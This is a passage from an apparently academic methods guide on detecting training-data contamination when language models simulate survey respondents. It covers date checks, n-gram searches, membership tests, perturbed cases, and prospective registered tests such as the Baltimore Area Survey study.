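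Other questions help to separate the two explanations. The war with Iran began after the Venezuela strike, so GPT-5.4 can't have trained on polls about it either, yet the error on whether the Iran operation was a good use of taxpayers' money was only 4.6 points. The error was larger, at 8.8 points, on statehood for Washington, DC, which is an old issue. An earlier Verasight study, *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* (Morris and Leff, 2026), found an error of only 3.8 points on interest in visiting a hypothetical "Trump Land" theme park, though there can hardly have been any polls on that to memorize. Errors in the same study averaged 12.1 points on politics and 23.4 on health care. Morris and Leff attribute the smaller error on politics both to the amount of text about politics and to the ease of predicting political answers from party. A gap in error between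 much-polled and new questions is therefore weak evidence of contamination unless party predicts answers to both equally well.

Pew Research Center ran a larger test. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports an average error of 12 points over nearly 300 questions, with errors above 15 points on about 28% of them. Pew's *Methodology* (2026) describes a design that leaves little room for direct leaks. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 to simulate real members of Pew's panel, giving it each person's demographics and 71 earlier answers. For two of the three surveys, they began the simulations the day after people finished answering, so the model can't have trained on the results. They used the other survey to test model settings, so it is less cleanly held out.

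Pew had asked more than 120 of these questions before. If old results in the training data helped much, errors on those questions should have been smaller. But Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026) reports an average error of 12 points on them too, regardless of how much opinion had changed over the years. The repeated questions might have been harder in other ways, but this is still evidence against a large benefit from earlier polling.

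Trump's approval is among the most heavily polled questions, yet the simulation put it at 46% in both January and April 2026, when the real figures were 37% and 34%. Pew had last measured approval that high in early 2025, at 47%. But the simulation also had 88% of Republicans approving, more than in any of the seven polls Pew had run since the start of 2025, which doesn't fit with the model repeating an old poll. The simulation exaggerated party loyalty, while Verasight's simulation made both parties' supporters too moderate and still came within about 2 points overall.

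Election forecasts made before the vote can't be inflated by results in the training data, because there are no results yet. In Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, simulated polls missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points (root mean square) across 14 races, compared with 6.4 for polling averages from the same day. A state's past votes predict much of that margin, so a simulator can come fairly close without leaked results.

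### Contamination or legitimate knowledge

A simulator should be allowed to use general knowledge about public opinion, such as the fact that Republicans tend to favor gun rights. Experienced pollsters use the same knowledge to guess the answers to questions nobody has asked, and a prompted model has little else to go on when a topic is new. Morris and Leff treat information about how different groups think as a requirement for success. Hu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94, across eight models, between scores on their benchmark and scores on MMLU-Pro, a test that demands broad knowledge. A test that removed everything a model had learned about public opinion would not test the simulator as people intend to use it.

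Pretraining can give a model the answer to a test question as well as general knowledge, and the score doesn't show which one the model used. There is little reason to simulate answers to a question once a poll on it has been published, as Morris and colleagues concede about Trump's approval. The simulator is useful for questions without polls, and its accuracy on polled questions may not carry over to them.

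A model can also give simulated people knowledge that many real people lack. In Pew Research Center's *How synthetic respondents express certainty and factual knowledge* (2026), 98% of simulated people knew that the First Amendment guarantees freedom of the press, compared with 52% of American adults. This happened despite instructions to the model that it was realistic for people not to know some things.

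Making the claim specific mostly resolves the dispute. Information from pretraining or conditioning is legitimate if the simulator will have the same kind of information about the cases it is used on. General knowledge of how groups differ meets this standard, but the published result for the test case does not, because a new case has no published result.

Polls and debates on closely related questions fall in between. Suppose a company wants to know what its users think of an assistant that comments on photos of skin, and several polls have already covered AI medical advice. The simulator can fairly draw on those polls if the company's future cases will also be on polled topics. Otherwise, they make it look more accurate than it will be on those cases. Developers often have to write rules for new abilities before anyone has polled the public about them, so the stricter standard, which counts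 related polls as contamination, is usually right for AI norms. Even if nobody has run a poll on a case, a year of newspaper debate before the test makes it a poor substitute for one that comes up next month.

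## Checking whether a model has seen the test material

A researcher who has to test on published material can look for signs that the model trained on it. She should start with dates, which are quick to check, and run every check on the exact model version that will make the predictions. She should also switch off web search, because it lets the model look up yesterday's poll whatever its training cutoff.

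### Comparing dates

For each case, she writes down the earliest date on which anyone outside the survey team could have read the answers, and compares it with the cutoff. The date of the journal article is often too late, because preprints, press releases and data files tend to come out earlier.

In a typical example, *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) tests GPT-4, which has a stated training cutoff of April 2023, on the 2021 wave of the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey of American families. That wave came out in October 2024, and downloading it requires registration.

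If the survey answers were published before the model's training cutoff, the model may have trained on them, though much published material never reaches a training set. If they were published later and the stated cutoff is right, the model can't have trained on them. But it could have trained on results from earlier waves of the same survey, which would help it predict the new answers if opinion moves slowly. So for each case, the researcher also needs the date when anyone first published answers to a similar question.

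### Searching open training data

Researchers can look for the test material directly in the training data of only a few models. Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* that the developers of commercial models such as GPT and Gemini release neither the parameters nor the training data, while open-weight models such as Llama come with parameters but no data. Pythia, OLMo 2 and Apertus are fully open, so anyone can search the text they were trained on.

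The usual method is to look for n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, used runs of 13 to find texts that OLMo 2 had not trained on. For each candidate text they calculated

overlap = number of its 13-grams that appear in the training data ÷ number of 13-grams it contains

and kept the text only if the overlap was below 20%. They searched the data from every stage of training, which a researcher should do too, because survey questions can turn up in the later stages as well as in the web text.

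Searching for shared runs of 13 tokens works better for long documents than for survey cases. A 25-token case contains 13 such runs, all of which include the middle token, so changing that token removes all the overlap. The invented mole case ("Says a mole in a photo looks harmless") is too short to contain even one run. For short cases, the researcher should search for shorter distinctive phrases, the survey's name and the published figures, then read the results.

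Matching pages need to be read because they may contain the questions without the answers, as a blank questionnaire would. A search that finds no matches is only weak evidence that the material was absent from the training data, since it misses paraphrases. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) cites work in which n-gram searches missed paraphrased test items that still raised models' scores.

The result also applies only to the model whose data she searched. Conde and colleagues find that fully open models don't yet perform as well as the others, so many researchers will want to simulate with a model whose training data they can't search. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, advise starting with small, open models anyway, partly because other researchers can then reproduce the work. A researcher who chooses a commercial model can still search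 an open corpus first. Developers collect much of their text from the same public web, so if a case and its answers appear in OLMo 2's data, it would be unwise to assume they are missing from GPT's.

### Asking the model to complete a case

With a closed model, the researcher has to look for evidence in its output. She can give it the first half of a case and ask for the rest word for word, remove one informative word and ask for it, or ask where the text comes from. She should include new cases written in the same style, because some completions are easy to guess. If the model restores the missing word in 25 of 40 published cases and 22 of 40 new ones, it is mostly guessing well. If it restores the word in only 6 of the new cases, it has probably trained on the published wording.

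A model that fails to complete the text may still have seen it. Developers train some models to avoid reproducing documents, and a model can retain the gist of a survey report without its exact wording. Asking a model for a question's source can wrongly suggest that it has seen the question, since it may name the General Social Survey only because the question sounds like one from that survey.

The most systematic study of this kind is by Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*. They tested 21 models on four published questionnaires that measure personality, values, moral concerns and "dark" traits such as narcissism. They measured contamination in three ways:

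- Item memorization. They gave the model a questionnaire's name and an item number, asked for the item, and measured how close the reply was in meaning to the real one. They also blanked out each item's most informative word and asked the model to supply it.
- Knowledge of scoring. The model had to say which trait each item measures and how many points each answer earns, including on items where agreement lowers the score.
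- Ability to hit a target score. The model had to choose the answer that would earn a given score on each item.

The table gives averages over the four questionnaires. The F1 score combines two kinds of error in matching items to traits, and a score of 1 means no errors.

| | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 | Qwen3-235B | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of recalled item to real item | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.32 for a short definition of the trait |
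| Share of missing words supplied | 0.39 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.16 to 0.41 for low-scoring models, depending on the questionnaire |
| Matching items to traits (F1) | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.20 for guessing among five traits |
| Error in points per answer | 0.44 | 0.01 | 1.06 | 1.60 for guessing on a five-point scale |
| Error in hitting a target score | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 1.73 for guessing on a five-point scale |

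Han and colleagues conclude that the popular questionnaires are heavily contaminated. The first two rows support this for GPT-5, which supplied about four in five of the missing words, but not for the average model, whose recalled items were no closer to the real ones than a dictionary-style definition would be.

The other three rows are weaker evidence than they look. Someone who had never seen the questionnaire could work out that "I see myself as someone who is reserved" measures extraversion and that disagreeing with it earns a high extraversion score. The models' results are consistent with this. Qwen3-235B supplied only 18% of the missing words but hit target scores almost as precisely as GPT-5, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplied 64% and missed its targets by 0.47 points on average. Newly written items measuring the same traits would have been a better comparison than random guessing,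 because a model can do well on those only by understanding them.

None of the three measures tests whether a model has learned how people answered, which is the information that inflates a simulator's score. But familiarity with a questionnaire could still distort a simulation. Han and colleagues mention the concern that models may reproduce the profiles expected from the scientific literature. A simulated conservative might then give a textbook conservative's answers to a values questionnaire, even if the rest of the prompt implies different ones.

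### Searching the predictions for copied text

When a simulator writes out its predictions, the researcher can also search them for phrases from the held-out answers. Any match could have come from the prompt or from pretraining, and she has to find out which.

In *Beyond Recall*, a study of personalization, Gulaya (2026) checked whether a model had seen the test material. The study used 14 public-domain autobiographies, each split in half. A model predicted how the author would respond to situations in the second half, using a description of the author and a list of facts, both drawn from the first half. Gulaya took 60 cases in which the prediction had improved sharply over one made under different conditions, and looked for runs of tokens that the prediction shared with the held-out passage.

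Only 9 of the 60 cases had any match, and the longest shared run was four tokens, far too short to be transcription. Gulaya then checked whether the shared phrases also appeared in the material given to the model. In six cases they did, as short generic phrases in the list of facts. In two, the phrase was specific to the author and was not in the prompt, so the model most likely recalled it from seeing the book in pretraining. The ninth match was a common English phrase. Removing the two suspected cases hardly changed the results.

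The order of these steps is worth copying because a phrase that is in the prompt needs no further explanation, and among the rest only a distinctive phrase is good evidence of pretraining recall. But the audit could miss recall in two ways. It sampled sharp improvements, and a model that remembered a passage would often have done well without any extra information, so the sample may contain less recall than the study as a whole. Matching wording also can't detect a prediction that gives the remembered answer in new words.

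A simulated rating can't be searched for phrases from the test material, because it is only a number. The researcher can ask the model for a written reason with each rating and search that, but the reason may not reflect how the model produced the rating.

### Asking for the published totals

A more direct check is to ask the model for the survey results. The researcher gives the model the survey's name, date, population and question, then asks what percentage of respondents chose each option. She repeats the request in fresh sessions and compares the model's figures with the real ones.

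A few exact hits can be luck. If a model can guess any result to within 10 points, and every whole number in that range is equally likely, it will be exactly right about once in 21 tries. Over 20 questions, guessing would produce about one exact hit on average, and five or more only about once in 500 such tests. Asking about a survey that never took place also helps. A model that confidently gives figures for it is making up plausible numbers, and may be doing the same for the real survey.

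Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, ran this check on a survey of 125 countries. The survey asked people whether they would give 1% of their income to fight climate change, and how many of their compatriots they thought would. The models had to predict each country's average answer to the second question. When Powdthavee and Geiger named the source and asked Claude for the published values, its figures were off by 8.0 percentage points on average. Using the global average for every country would have given an average error of only 5.4 points.

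They also swapped the countries' names while leaving the rest of each description unchanged. A model relying on remembered results should follow the name, but the average error changed by less than a point. When the models had only the name, their predictions had almost no correlation with the real values. (The prompts for those predictions told the models not to use remembered survey results, so that last finding would be weak evidence alone.)

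Together, these results make it unlikely that the models had memorized this survey. Powdthavee and Geiger suggest that web-scraping tools may have missed the country figures because the survey's website shows them only when a visitor hovers over a map or runs a query. They also point out that the recall test is uninformative for two of their models, which would have failed it in any case because their training cutoffs came before the results were published.

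Even for a later model, failing to reproduce a total doesn't prove that the total had no effect. If 62% of people objected to something, a model that can't reproduce the figure might still lean toward objecting because it trained on a dozen articles reporting that most people did.

### Statistical membership tests

Membership tests use a model's token probabilities to estimate whether it was trained on a particular text. They rely on the fact that training on a text raises the probability the model assigns to that text's tokens.

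A well-known score called Min-K% uses only the tokens the model found hardest to predict. The researcher runs the text through the model, records the probability it gave to each token given the ones before, and selects the lowest k%, such as the lowest 20%. The score is the average log probability of the selected tokens:

score = (1 ÷ number of selected tokens) × Σ log p(token | preceding tokens)

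In a text of ten tokens, the least probable 20% is two tokens. If their probabilities are 0.10 and 0.05, the score is −2.65. If they are 0.01 and 0.002, it is −5.41. The higher score suggests that the model was trained on the text, because a new text usually contains a few words to which the model assigns a low probability.

Ordinary phrasing also produces high scores. Many survey questions begin with some version of "do you favor or oppose", so a new question can score high even if the model has never seen it. The researcher therefore needs comparison texts that the model did not train on but that otherwise resemble the test cases. Texts published after the training cutoff are a bad choice, because a membership test can appear to succeed by detecting differences in topic and style. Braun describes research showing that, on several standard test collections, a classifier could use such differences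 to separate older texts from newer ones without using the language model.

Shi and colleagues built a fairer test from OLMo 2's training data. They matched texts the model had trained on with others as similar as possible in vocabulary, length and, where they could, date and quality. A classifier given only the words then had an AUC of 0.50, no better than guessing. Of the 18 membership tests they tried, the best had an average AUC of 0.68. Min-K% averaged 0.66, rising from 0.61 on the smallest model (1 billion parameters) to 0.70 on the largest (32 billion). Most of that rise had occurred by the 13-billion-parameter model.

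The averages overstate how well these tests detect survey questions, because curated math problems from a later stage of training were much easier to detect than other material. On text from the first stage, which includes the ordinary web pages where polls appear, Min-K% had an AUC of 0.57 and the test with the best overall average had 0.59. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the two sets of texts, AUCs changed by as much as 0.42, more than twice the difference between guessing and their best result.

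An AUC of 0.57 is nearly useless for deciding whether a single test case was in the training data. Suppose 30% of the test cases were, and the researcher sets the threshold so that the detector wrongly flags 20% of the others. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the detector will catch about 28% of the cases that were in the training data. A flagged case then has a 37% chance of having been in the training data and an unflagged one a 28% chance, so the result barely changes her initial estimate of 30%.

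Checking is hard partly because the line between texts that were in the training data and texts that weren't is blurred. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes that a text absent from the training data may overlap heavily with texts that were there, and that a lightly edited copy no longer matches the original string. A text that appeared only once is also hard to detect because it has only a slight effect on the model.

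Testing a whole file is easier, because many weak signals can add up. Braun describes a test by Oren and colleagues that uses the order of the items. When someone posts a dataset, its items appear in a particular order, and a model that trained on the file may find that order more probable than others. The researcher joins the items in the published order, computes the log probability of the whole text, and repeats this for, say, 99 random orders:

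p-value = (1 + number of shuffled orders at least as probable as the published one) ÷ (1 + number of shuffled orders)

If the published order beats all 99 shuffled orders, the p-value is 0.01. That is strong evidence that the model trained on the file, provided the published order was arbitrary.

Questionnaires often break that condition. A question about whether someone is married comes before one about their spouse's job, and any competent model will assign that order a higher probability whether or not it trained on the survey. The test is safer for cases that were listed in random order, or for the order of participants in a data file. It also misses leaks in other forms, such as a paraphrase, a rearranged copy or a single case quoted in an article.

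All these scores require the probability that the model assigns to text the researcher supplies, and many commercial services don't provide that probability. She may not be able to compute the scores for the models people most often use as simulators.

### Changing the case

She can also alter the cases and check whether the model's predictions change as people's judgments do. One option is to reword a case without changing its meaning, which should leave the ratings about the same. Another is to keep the wording almost intact but change a morally important detail. If the model then repeats the verdict on the original, it may be recalling that verdict. Either way, she needs new human ratings of the altered cases, because she could be wrong about how people will react.

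Schröder and colleagues made the second kind of change. Besides Centaur, they tested GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The table shows average ratings for five of their pairs, on the scale from −4 to 4.

| Change to the scenario | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Stopping a wife from leaving home → from leaving Earth | −3.00 → −0.06 | −3.98 → −3.67 |
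| Closing an elevator on a neighbor → on a mosquito | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Breaking a wounded fighter's hand for information → taking his hand | −2.30 → −1.16 | −3.94 → −2.59 |
| Copying a classmate's exam answers → notes about the exam | −2.24 → −1.27 | −3.80 → −2.37 |

In the first three pairs, the model's rating barely changed, as it would if the model were recalling the original verdict. In the last two, its rating changed slightly more than people's did. All the originals came from published studies, so memory alone doesn't easily explain why the model kept its verdict in only some pairs. The first three changes are tiny or absurd, and a model might well miss the one-letter change in the beard scenario or treat it as a typo.

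To separate recall from inattention, the researcher can write new pairs and make the same kinds of change to them. If the model fails to revise its verdicts on those just as often, the problem is inattention, because it had no published verdicts to remember. If it revises them as people do and fails only on the published pairs, recall is the better explanation.

A model that handles the altered cases well may still have recalled the answers to the originals. The researcher can then report the score on the altered cases, which is closer to what she wanted to know.

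### Comparing published with unpublished answers

The remaining check compares the simulator's accuracy on published answers with its accuracy on comparable unpublished ones. If leaked answers raise the score, accuracy should be higher on the published answers.

*Benchmark Leakage Trap* (2026) shows how large that difference can be. It deliberately trained a recommender model on some of the test data, then scored the leaked and unleaked test items separately. On a set of film ratings, the leak raised the AUC by 29.3% for the leaked items and by only 2.6% for the others.

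The best-known comparison of simulated and real participants is *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024). It covers 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 treatment effects, which are differences in average answers between people who saw one text and people who saw another. GPT-4 simulated the participants, and the effects in its answers correlated at 0.85 with the real ones. The correlation was 0.90 for the studies that were still unpublished and so could not have been in its training data.

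Ashokkumar led the final version, which covers more than 119,000 participants and appeared in *Nature* in July 2026, as taz's *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft* reports. The correlation again stayed high for studies not published or posted before the cutoff.

The correlation was slightly higher for the unpublished studies, which is good evidence against the simplest objection, that GPT-4 was reciting published findings. If most of its accuracy had come from recitation, the correlation should have been much lower for those studies.

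The comparison can't rule out that leaks raised the score, because the unpublished studies may have been easier to predict. A correlation tends to rise when the real effects in a set differ more from one another, even if the predictions are no more precise. Without any leaks, the published studies might have scored 0.80 and the unpublished ones 0.90. The comparison would then miss a leak that raised the published studies' correlation by a few hundredths. The 0.85 also covers all 70 experiments, not just the published ones.

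A model may also have seen published studies similar to an unpublished one. If ten earlier papers had tested similar messages, GPT-4 could have learned from them which messages tend to work, so the comparison doesn't show how it would do on a subject nobody has studied. A correlation also doesn't show whether the simulated effects are the right size. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes that they were about twice as large as the real ones.

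The researcher can correct for differences in difficulty by running an older model on the same two sets. In an invented example, the older model's training cutoff comes before either set was published, while the newer model could have trained on the first.

| | Published before the newer cutoff | Not yet published | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 66% | 62% | 4 points |
| Newer model | 80% | 70% | 10 points |

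The older model can't have trained on either set of answers, so its 4 points reflect easier cases. The other 6 points are an estimate of what the leak added. This estimate assumes that general progress would have raised scores on both sets equally, which is more believable when the sets cover the same topics and use the same answer scales.

Powdthavee and Geiger also compared older and newer models, but without a set of unpublished answers. Claude 3 Haiku, whose cutoff came six months before their survey's results were published, had an average error of 7.3 points, while the later Claude Haiku 4.5 had an average error of 8.3. Two versions of Llama showed the same pattern, with an error of 5.2 points for the version from before publication and 6.8 for the one from after. Memorization should have made the later versions more accurate, so these results are evidence against it, but the later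 versions also differ from the earlier ones in many other ways.

### Recognizing a case and recalling its answer

These checks can find nothing even when a model is known to have seen the test material. Braun developed a test that looks for traces of training in a model's internal activations, but it detected nothing in models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test sets. A researcher whose checks find nothing should report which ones she ran and what each could have detected, and shouldn't describe her test material as uncontaminated.

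Positive results are just as easy to overread. Braun cites work by Magar and Schwartz that separates memorization, in which a model has stored a test item, from exploitation, in which the stored item changes its answer. They found that a model can memorize an item without exploiting it. A simulator might complete the mole case word for word and still predict Dana's rating from her other answers, because the ratings were never online or because it didn't use them.

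If a model recognizes some of the test cases, that is a reason to score them separately, not to throw them out. If agreement is no higher on those cases than on similar ones the model can't complete, the leak probably had little effect on the score. If agreement is much higher, the researcher should base her forecast for new cases on the other cases.

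## Collecting judgments the model cannot have seen

The surest way to rule out contamination is a prospective test, in which the researcher registers her predictions before anyone has made the judgments. The training data then can't include those judgments, whatever cutoff the developer states.

### The order of events

The steps have to happen in this order:

1. Finalize the cases. The researcher settles the wording, the answer options and the order of the questions. She also looks for earlier polls on similar questions and keeps a list of them.
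2. Freeze the simulator. This covers the exact model version, the prompt, the settings and the code that turns the model's replies into ratings.
3. Run the simulator and register the results. The raw replies, the predictions, the baselines, the planned analysis and the threshold for success all go to a public registry that records the date. If the predictions might influence participants, she keeps them sealed until the survey closes.
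4. Ask people.
5. Score the predictions as planned, and report any departure from the plan.

Registration also stops her from choosing a flattering measure of agreement once she has seen the answers.

### The Baltimore Area Survey

Bafna and colleagues ran a test like this in their study of Baltimore and neighboring Baltimore County. GPT-4.1 predicted how the 1,271 simulated respondents, built from 2025 answers, would respond to 22 candidate questions for 2026. The questions covered local businesses, plans to move, travel and whether people had opened their windows. The researchers registered the predictions on July 8, 2026, before the survey began, and 1,161 residents then answered it.

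The test covers three statistics for each question: the average answer, the variance of the answers, and the difference between two groups' averages. For each statistic, Bafna and colleagues ranked the questions by prediction and by human result, then correlated the two rankings. Because the 2026 respondents were a new sample, the test can't show whether the simulator predicts individuals.

| Ranking of questions by | Simulator (ρ) | Two halves of the human sample | Most similar 2025 question | Average of 2025 questions in the same module |
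|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Variance | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| City minus county | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.21 | −0.05 |
| Black minus White | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.40 | −0.03 |
| Conservative minus liberal | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.35 | −0.07 |
| Full-time minus unemployed | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

The second column of figures is a rough ceiling, and the last two are baselines that use only the 2025 human answers.

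For average answers, the simulator did much better than either baseline but fell well short of the ceiling. With only 22 questions, the estimate is imprecise, and its 95% interval runs from 0.34 to 0.90. The baselines were also easy to beat. One of them looked for the 2025 question with the most similar wording, and it matched all four questions about how often people walk, bike, drive or take transit to a question about religious attendance.

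The simulator was poor at predicting which questions would divide people, and the similar-wording baseline did better. The simulated respondents agreed with each other too much. Their answers had an average variance of 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 for real residents. In the simulation, 85% of people walked a few times a week, compared with 16% of real residents.

The high correlation for city and county mostly reflects the simulator getting the direction of the difference right, which it did on 86% of the questions. When Bafna and colleagues ranked the questions by the size of the gap and ignored its direction, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.48. For Black and White residents, it fell from 0.68 to −0.05. A user of this simulator could often tell which group would give the higher answer, but would learn little about which questions had the largest racial gaps.

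The simulator got the direction of the difference between conservatives and liberals right on 52% of questions, about the same as chance. The two groups differed by only 0.15 standard deviations on average, so there was little difference to predict. The simulator had also failed on ideology in a pilot on the 2024 survey.

These figures use predictions that were corrected after registration. A coding error had discarded valid simulated answers to four questions, so Bafna and colleagues recalculated the predictions from the stored replies. With the original predictions, the correlation is 0.62 for average answers and 0.36 for ideology, and the employment result (0.43) misses its threshold. The correction used no 2026 answers and seems reasonable, but it was possible only because they had kept the raw replies. Running the scoring code on a few made-up replies before registration might have caught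 the error.

### What an advance prediction leaves open

The Baltimore design rules out memorized 2026 answers, but the model's training data may have included answers to similar questions. Only nine of the 22 questions were entirely new. Three had appeared before with a different answer scale, and ten had been in the 2024 survey.

One of those ten questions, on whether any windows had been open in the past 24 hours, was also in the 2025 survey, so the prompt contained each person's 2025 answer. Every simulated respondent repeated the answer given by the person it simulated, so the predicted average was 0.36, the same as in 2025. The real average in 2026 was 0.62.

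Bafna and colleagues excluded six other questions from the main test because they overlapped with the 2025 survey. The simulated respondents copied their earlier answers to these too, and this time copying worked well because opinion had hardly changed. Including the six questions would have raised the correlation for average answers from 0.71 to 0.86. A prospective test can therefore still overstate accuracy if it includes questions that the prompt already answers.

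Dropping the ten questions from 2024 raised the correlation to 0.80, so there is no sign that the model relied on results from that year. With only 12 questions left, the increase could easily be chance. A stricter check would compare the simulator with the 2024 results. Among 44 questions that the survey asked in both 2025 and 2026, the averages fell in almost the same order both years (ρ = 0.98). When a question has a past result, that result is probably a better forecast than the simulator's.

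The model may also have trained on years of local news about vacant lots, housing costs and Johns Hopkins University, all of which came up in the survey. That is a fair advantage if the simulator will be used to screen next year's questions about Baltimore, because the topics of those questions will have had similar coverage.

### Predicting a megastudy with hidden results

A test can also work if the answers exist but nobody outside the survey team has seen them. Pfänder's Silicon Sample Benchmark (2026), which Bafna and colleagues cite as a precedent for their design, collects predictions of a megastudy's results before those results are revealed. A megastudy tests many interventions at once on one large sample, with the same control group and outcome measures.

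*Preregistration* (2026) probably describes this megastudy. It is on Pfänder's website and dates from April, before data collection began. The megastudy tests 20 ways of strengthening Americans' trust in climate scientists, including an interview with an oceanographer, a quiz and three chatbots. People in the control group read about neckties, baseball or dances. Everyone then rates climate scientists' competence, integrity, benevolence and openness on sliders from 0 to 100.

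The shared design makes the 20 effects easy to compare, but 20 is a small sample. The organizers also chose the most promising interventions from more than 100 proposals, so the effects may be close together. If every intervention raises trust by between 2 and 4 points, a simulator could predict each effect to within a point and still rank them badly. The evaluation should therefore report the average error as well as a rank correlation, and compare the simulator with a baseline that predicts the same effect for every intervention.

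Hiding results is weaker protection than predicting before the data exist, because it depends on how the people holding the data behave. They shouldn't tune the simulator, and nobody should post early findings or present them at a conference before the predictions are in.

### Testing on answers given after the cutoff

If a survey has already taken place, the researcher can test a model whose training cutoff came before the answers. This costs much less than a new survey, but she has to trust the developer's stated cutoff and trust herself not to have looked at the answers while writing the prompt.

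*A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compares simulated answers with annual surveys of cybersecurity staff from 2017 to 2025. It includes GPT-3.5, whose training ended in 2021, to test whether agreement drops after that year. A drop wouldn't prove that the earlier scores came from memory, because the profession may have changed. If agreement holds steady, memory could still explain the earlier scores, since a simulator that gives the same answers for every year will do well when opinion is stable.

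Whether a test on later answers excludes contamination depends on which cutoff the study uses. Bafna and colleagues cite *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) as an example of testing on answers given after a model's training cutoff, but the cutoff in that study is a date in the survey data. Jia and colleagues used a long-running panel of Dutch households, built descriptions of people from their answers before 2023, and predicted the same people's answers from 2023 and 2024. The models they used, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, are all newer than those answers. The study tests whether old answers predict later ones, but it doesn't exclude contamination.

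The panel's access rules restrict the sharing of individual records, but totals may be public. On the panel's regular yearly questions, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of answers when given no information about the person and 53.1% when given the most detailed description. On one-off surveys, the most detailed description raised the figure only from 44.5% to 45.2%. Leaked totals could have raised the scores both with and without a description, so the gain from personal information is probably more trustworthy than the scores.

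### New cases, unpublished archives and private test sets

A researcher can also write new cases and collect a small set of answers to them, without registering anything in advance. If the cases really are new, the model being tested can't have trained on them or their answers. A language model asked to write the cases may produce variations on published ones. Using the model being tested to write them is riskier still, because it may produce more cases that are easy for it to judge.

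Hommel and Arslan (2025) show how much a score can change on new material. Their model estimates how strongly people's answers to different questionnaire items correlate. Its accuracy for pairs of items, measured by how well its estimates matched the correlations in human data, fell from 0.71 in a pilot to 0.59 in a preregistered test on newly written items. For correlations between whole scales, which combine several items, accuracy fell only from 0.89 to 0.84. The new items may have been harder, so the drop is not a direct measure of leakage. But a user with new items should expect an accuracy closer to 0.59 for item pairs.

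Using unpublished archives avoids the cost of a new survey. A city council may have a consultation it never released, and a polling company may have thousands of private results. Hewitt and colleagues included unpublished experiments in the archive they used to test GPT-4, which did at least as well as human forecasters across the whole archive. Human forecasts are a useful baseline for any test on unseen answers because they show how accurate predictions based on ordinary knowledge of public opinion would be.

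Researchers need to check whether the results of an "unpublished" study have already appeared in a talk, a grant report or a press release. Unpublished studies may also differ from published ones, for instance if researchers shelved them because the results were uninteresting. If the answers are old, a model trained on text about later events may give today's opinion when the correct answer is the opinion of five years ago, and the researcher would then underestimate its accuracy.

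A custodian keeps the private test set, scores each simulator and returns only the result, so many teams can use the same human answers without seeing them. The custodian has to limit the number of submissions and should return one overall score, because case-by-case feedback would let a team work out the answers. Outsiders can't inspect the cases, so they have to trust that the custodian removed near-copies of published questions and sampled the cases fairly.

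### Models trained only on older text

A researcher can use a model trained only on text from before a set date instead of finding new answers. Any later judgment can then serve as test material, even a famous poll. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) describes a test of this kind by Kozlowski and colleagues (2024). They used GPT-3, whose training text ended in October 2019, to predict how Democrats and Republicans would differ over Covid-19 policies. Its predictions matched the real difference in 84% of cases.

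The model can't have trained on polls about a pandemic that hadn't started, so its success in predicting their results is good evidence that older text contains useful information about later disagreements. But these predictions don't take much insight into the pandemic. A rule that Democrats will favor more government action might also get most of the cases right, so the model should be compared with that rule.

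This method depends on accurate dates. A web page from 2018 may contain a paragraph added in 2021, and a developer who filters by the page's original date will let that paragraph through. Later training can also bring in newer material, so the date cutoff has to cover instruction tuning as well as pretraining.

A good result with the older model doesn't show that a current model would be equally accurate, because the current model differs in size and later training and may have memorized answers that the older model had to infer. Training a large new model just for a validation is far too expensive for most researchers, so those who choose this method will usually have to accept a weaker simulator.

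### Web search, model updates and stored prompts

Web search can undo any of these precautions except a true prospective test. Pew Research Center ran its January 2026 survey from the 20th to the 26th, and its *Appendix B* (2026) dates the simulations to March and April. By then, a model with web access could have looked up any results already public. Date filters miss updated pages, so the researcher should switch search off entirely and check the logs to confirm the model didn't use it.

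In a prospective test, search can't retrieve answers that haven't been collected yet, though it can still retrieve last year's. If people will use the simulator with search on, the researcher should test it that way and save every page it retrieves. Otherwise, she should leave search off.

Commercial models can also change without notice. A general name such as "GPT-4.1" may point to different versions over time, so Bafna and colleagues recorded a dated version, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14. The provider can retire even a dated version, and then nobody can use the simulator that passed the test. Predictions registered before the results come out remain a valid record, but rerunning the simulation on a newer model afterward is not a prospective test.

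The researcher can detect changes by running the same prompts every week and comparing the replies, but steady replies can still be inaccurate. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) reports on a study in which Jahn, Klinke and colleagues repeated a survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves, with human samples and with respondents simulated by ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. The simulated samples could reproduce their own results well while matching the human results less closely.

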